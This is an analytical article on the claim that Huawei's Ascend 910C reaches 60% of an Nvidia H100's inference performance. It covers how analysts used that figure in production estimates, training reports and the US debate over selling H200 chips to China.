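Scores of 60% in February 2025 and 90% in June could both be accurate, because Huawei kept working on Ascend inference until April 30. Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, said it did not meet customers' basic needs until then. His account does not confirm the 60% figure, because it does not compare Huawei's chips with the H100, and Huawei could have met customers' needs partly by giving them more chips.

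In a leaked transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors, Liang equates about 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 Blackwell chips, a ratio of four to one. Tom's Hardware puts a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 180,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, which is 2,500 per chip, or about 2.5 H100s. A quarter of that is about 63% of an H100, surprisingly close to the claimed 60%.

The match is probably a coincidence, because Liang was apparently referring to the newer Ascend 950 series. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 910Cs would equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic, or about three 910Cs per Blackwell chip. With that ratio, the same conversion puts the 910C at 79% to 87% of an H100, close to the ratio of their peak speeds. The conversion depends on the number format, since Blackwell supports 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 does not.

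Liang was describing hardware allocated to DeepSeek, not reporting a benchmark. Tech Buzz China considers 4:1 a reasonable planning ratio for inference with software optimized for Ascend. For training the largest models, it puts the ratio between 8:1 and 10:1.

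## How analysts used the figure to judge Chinese chips

Some analysts took the 60% figure as a sign that Huawei was becoming a serious rival to Nvidia, and others took it as proof that Huawei was falling behind. Both readings are possible because 60% of an H100 is impressive for a company under US sanctions but poor for a chip that came out two years after the H100. Few of their conclusions depend on the exact number. Replacing 60% with 80% raises an estimate of Huawei's total computing power by a third, but estimates of how many chips it made in 2025 differ more than threefold.

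### The figure as a sign of strength

Early press coverage treated the figure as bad news for Nvidia. In late January 2025, the success of DeepSeek's R1 had wiped more than $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a single day. Wccftech suggested in a headline that the 910C could trigger another sell-off.

Yao Xin, the head of the Chinese cloud company PPIO, told the Chinese outlet Qbit AI that he expected many kinds of inference chip to flourish and Nvidia's monopoly to weaken, because inference takes less powerful chips and smaller clusters than training. His example was the 910C, which he said reached 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, summarized Yao's argument in ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*.

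The same interview article reported a rush to buy Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for China. It put the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's but described the chip as more than adequate for inference because of its memory bandwidth. Tencent had reportedly ordered 100,000 to 200,000 of them. This demand supports Yao's view that inference doesn't need the fastest chips, although the buyers were still choosing Nvidia.

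Ding told readers to keep Yao's biases in mind. PPIO sells inference from thousands of small sites across China, so it would benefit from a market with many suitable chips. Ding also warned that some comparisons between Chinese and Nvidia chips don't specify whether they used the full DeepSeek model or a distilled one. The week before, he had translated an article on that problem, ChinAI's *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"*, about chips that could not yet run the full version. If the 60% came from a small distilled model, it would be weak evidence that the 910C could compete in serving the full R1.

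Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS treated the figure as a warning. In March 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* relayed that DeepSeek had found Ascend chips unattractive for training but about 60% as good as an H100 for inference. Allen thought the inference result mattered greatly because inference was taking up a growing share of AI computing. He cited a Barclays forecast that it would account for 70% of demand by 2026.

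Allen did not think Huawei had caught up. His industry sources said DeepSeek had judged CANN very negatively and expected it to take years to become a viable alternative. In testimony to a House committee the next month, he added that many purchased Ascend chips were underused for lack of compatible software (Allen, 2025, *DeepSeek*). But he saw a viable Chinese alternative to Nvidia as a danger that US export controls should try to prevent.

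### The figure as proof of weakness

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another US think tank, also supported export controls, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), he argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and that the controls were therefore working. He stated the 60% figure in three different ways.

McGuire wrote that DeepSeek researchers had found the 910C to perform 60% as well as the H100. The news reports gave the same figure, but specifically for inference. McGuire left out that word and used the figure as evidence that Nvidia's H200 was far better for training than any chip available in China. An inference test cannot show that, because slow connections between chips and frequent failures can matter more in training than the speed of each chip.

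Later he wrote that the H100 was "60 percent better" than the 910C. If the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's performance, the H100 is about 67% better. An H100 that was only 60% better would put the 910C at 62.5%, so the error slightly favors Huawei.

In an appendix, McGuire made a larger error, writing that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads memory at 4.8 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s. In a decode test limited by memory bandwidth, a chip with 60% of the H100's throughput would have only about 42% of the H200's, so McGuire again made the 910C look better than the original claim did.

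His main argument rests on production volume and total processing performance (TPP), the measure of peak arithmetic speed in US export rules, so it does not depend on the 60% figure. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. At 752 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, compared with about 15,800 for the H100 and H200.

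McGuire multiplied each chip's TPP by the number of chips he expected each company to make. Even if Huawei made 800,000 910Cs in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he had found, it would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. He expected that share to fall to 2% by 2027. These calculations use advertised speeds rather than test results. Huawei would still be far behind if the 910C were counted as 60% of an H100, which would lower the 5% to about 4%, or as a full H100, which would raise it to between 6% and 7%.

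The 60% figure matters more in McGuire's answer to the objection that the 910C's specifications come close to the H100's. He replied that its real-world performance was much worse, but six months earlier Huawei had published R1 results that put the 910C at about 90% of an H100. His other reply, that China could not make enough 910Cs, is more convincing.

### How much the ratio matters

In March 2025 the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim estimated from specifications that the 910C had about 80% of the H100's performance. His estimate therefore describes what the hardware could do with software as good as Nvidia's. The 60% figure supposedly describes the performance developers actually got, so both could be right. Heim concluded that the total quantity of computing power mattered more than the performance of a single chip.

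Mixing theoretical peak with achieved performance can produce misleading results. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) took 60% of the H100's theoretical peak and got 593 TFLOP/s for the 910C. That is about 80% of the 910C's own peak, which would mean the chip was running very efficiently and suggest excellent software. But they also noted that a real H100 reaches only 700 to 750 TFLOP/s in matrix multiplication. Taking 60% of that gives 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, or 56% to 60% of the 910C's peak, which would suggest mediocre software.

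To compare total quantities, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed production estimates, put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs. Those 910Cs equal about 392,000 H100s if each has 60% of an H100's performance, or about 522,000 at 80%.

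| Estimate for 2025 | Chips | H100-equivalents at 60% | H100-equivalents at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| McGuire, median case for the 910C | 400,000 | 240,000 | 320,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, 910C only | 653,000 | 392,000 | 522,000 |
| McGuire, high case for the 910C | 800,000 | 480,000 | 640,000 |

SemiAnalysis's count combined with the pessimistic 60% gives more than twice as much Chinese computing power as the Commerce Department's count combined with the optimistic 80%. The table treats all of the department's 200,000 chips as 910Cs, which probably overstates their power, since other Chinese AI chips were weaker.

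The counts may differ partly because SemiAnalysis included chips built around the more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for Huawei. The Commerce Department's figure was for chips that China would make, so it may have left out those with TSMC dies. But Patel and colleagues dismissed the reported 200,000 as very inaccurate.

Converting dies into finished chips adds more uncertainty. Allen's sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, the step that joins the two dies to their memory. Two million dies would therefore yield about 750,000 working 910Cs instead of a million.

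Each package also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the compute dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had bought enough foreign HBM for 1.6 million 910Cs, but expected Huawei to run out by the end of 2025. They thought the Chinese supplier CXMT could make only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. McGuire attributed a similar estimate to SemiAnalysis, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, but for 2025. He may have confused the two years or used an older estimate.

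### Training on Huawei's chips

The evidence on training is worse for Huawei than a score of 60% suggests, although little of it is specific to the 910C. Tom's Hardware recounts reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The reports blamed unstable performance, gaps in CANN and slow connections between chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. Patel and colleagues also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

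These accounts do not say which Ascend chip DeepSeek used. Blablová and Rahman mention an unconfirmed rumor that it was the older 910B. The problems would probably have affected the 910C too, since it uses the same software and very similar dies, but the failure does not measure the 910C's performance.

Other companies had trained models on Chinese hardware by then. The Chinese company iFLYTEK reportedly did so in January 2024, before the 910C was widely available. Huawei had also trained models on Ascend, but Blablová and Rahman found that its publicly disclosed runs used only several thousand chips. Developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

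The clearest reported case of training on the 910C is the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 chips, which the Shenzhen government announced in June 2026. The team said it had updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion weights, which is harder than the common method of training only a small set of added weights.

But post-training uses far less data than the initial training, for which DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens. If the announcement is accurate, the 910C can handle some large training jobs. Without a running time, though, analysts can't use the announcement to calculate the chip's performance as a percentage of an H100's.

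Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China examined whether this was technically plausible. The claim adds little to what is known about the 910C because "domestic" could refer to several companies' chips.

### The H200 debate

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Until then, the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. The decision made Huawei's competitiveness a practical question, because there would be less reason to withhold Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were competitive.

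The officials behind the decision reportedly looked at whole systems. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that they had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. They had also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

Even if each 910C has only 60% of an H100's performance, Huawei's 384-chip system would outperform Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei's chips would equal about 230 H100s at 60% and about 307 at 80%. The Blackwell chips equal about 180 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and more in 4-bit.

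John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, accepted in the letter that Huawei's system did better on a single-system benchmark. He objected that it used more than five times as many chips, and that the important measure was a country's total computing power. A company with limited chip production can build fewer systems if each one needs 384 chips. McGuire estimated that even under his most generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

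The production forecast was the weaker part of the case for selling the H200. Epoch AI, a research institute, later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, including only about 430,000 910Cs. If officials expected three million 910Cs, their forecast was about seven times too high, a much larger error than any plausible error in the 60% figure.

McGuire feared that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But in *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former White House official, told a Senate committee in June that China had received no H200s as of April and that the Commerce Department had attached fairly restrictive conditions to the sales. Feith thought resistance from the Chinese government might be as much to blame for the delay as the US rules.

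### The Ascend 950

Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C in arithmetic. Its TPP is about 8,000, compared with 12,000 for the 910C, and Epoch AI puts its FP8 speed at 1,000 TFLOP/s, about half the H100's. McGuire had noticed the drop in Huawei's published plans and suggested that the company was struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI similarly attributes the drop to smaller dies, which Huawei shrank from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because small dies are less likely to contain a defect.

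A single percentage describes the 950 even less well than it describes the 910C. The 950DT has 119% of the H100's memory bandwidth, while the 950PR has only 48%. If the 950DT used its hardware as well as the H100 does, it would run prefill at about half the H100's speed and decode slightly faster than the H100. Both 950 chips also come in many versions. Shan and Patel found that the versions differed in core count, memory and cache sizes, and they ran their own tests on a 950PR with 28 matrix cores.

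Analysts disagree about the software too. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and expects the 950's real performance to fall further short of Nvidia's than the specifications suggest. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

Nvidia still leads by a wide margin in estimates of total output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it estimates for Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes this as a 25-fold gap. McGuire's timetable looks less reliable. He expected Huawei to have nothing better than an H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, but Huawei has since moved its next chips forward by several quarters, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend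 NPUs* (Shilov, 2026).

Huawei's supporters now tend to compare whole systems rather than single chips, which makes Huawei look much better. *昇騰950算力是英偉達同級別6.7倍* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), put a cluster of Ascend 950s at 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's equivalent. Huawei's largest 950 system has 8,192 chips. If the Nvidia system was one of its 72-chip racks, Huawei used 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the power, so each Nvidia chip was about 17 times as powerful as each Huawei chip. McGuire had forecast a 17-fold gap for 2027 as evidence of Huawei's weakness.

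Other Chinese companies compare their chips with Nvidia's H200. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX claims to beat the H200 on selected metrics.

In December 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax compared the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's M4 model produced 1,589 tokens per second per chip in decode, matching rival models on the GB300. This is more precise than the 60% claim, but the chips ran different models, and M4 moves part of its key-value cache to solid-state drives to make up for limited memory. The result could therefore owe as much to M4's design as to Huawei's chip.
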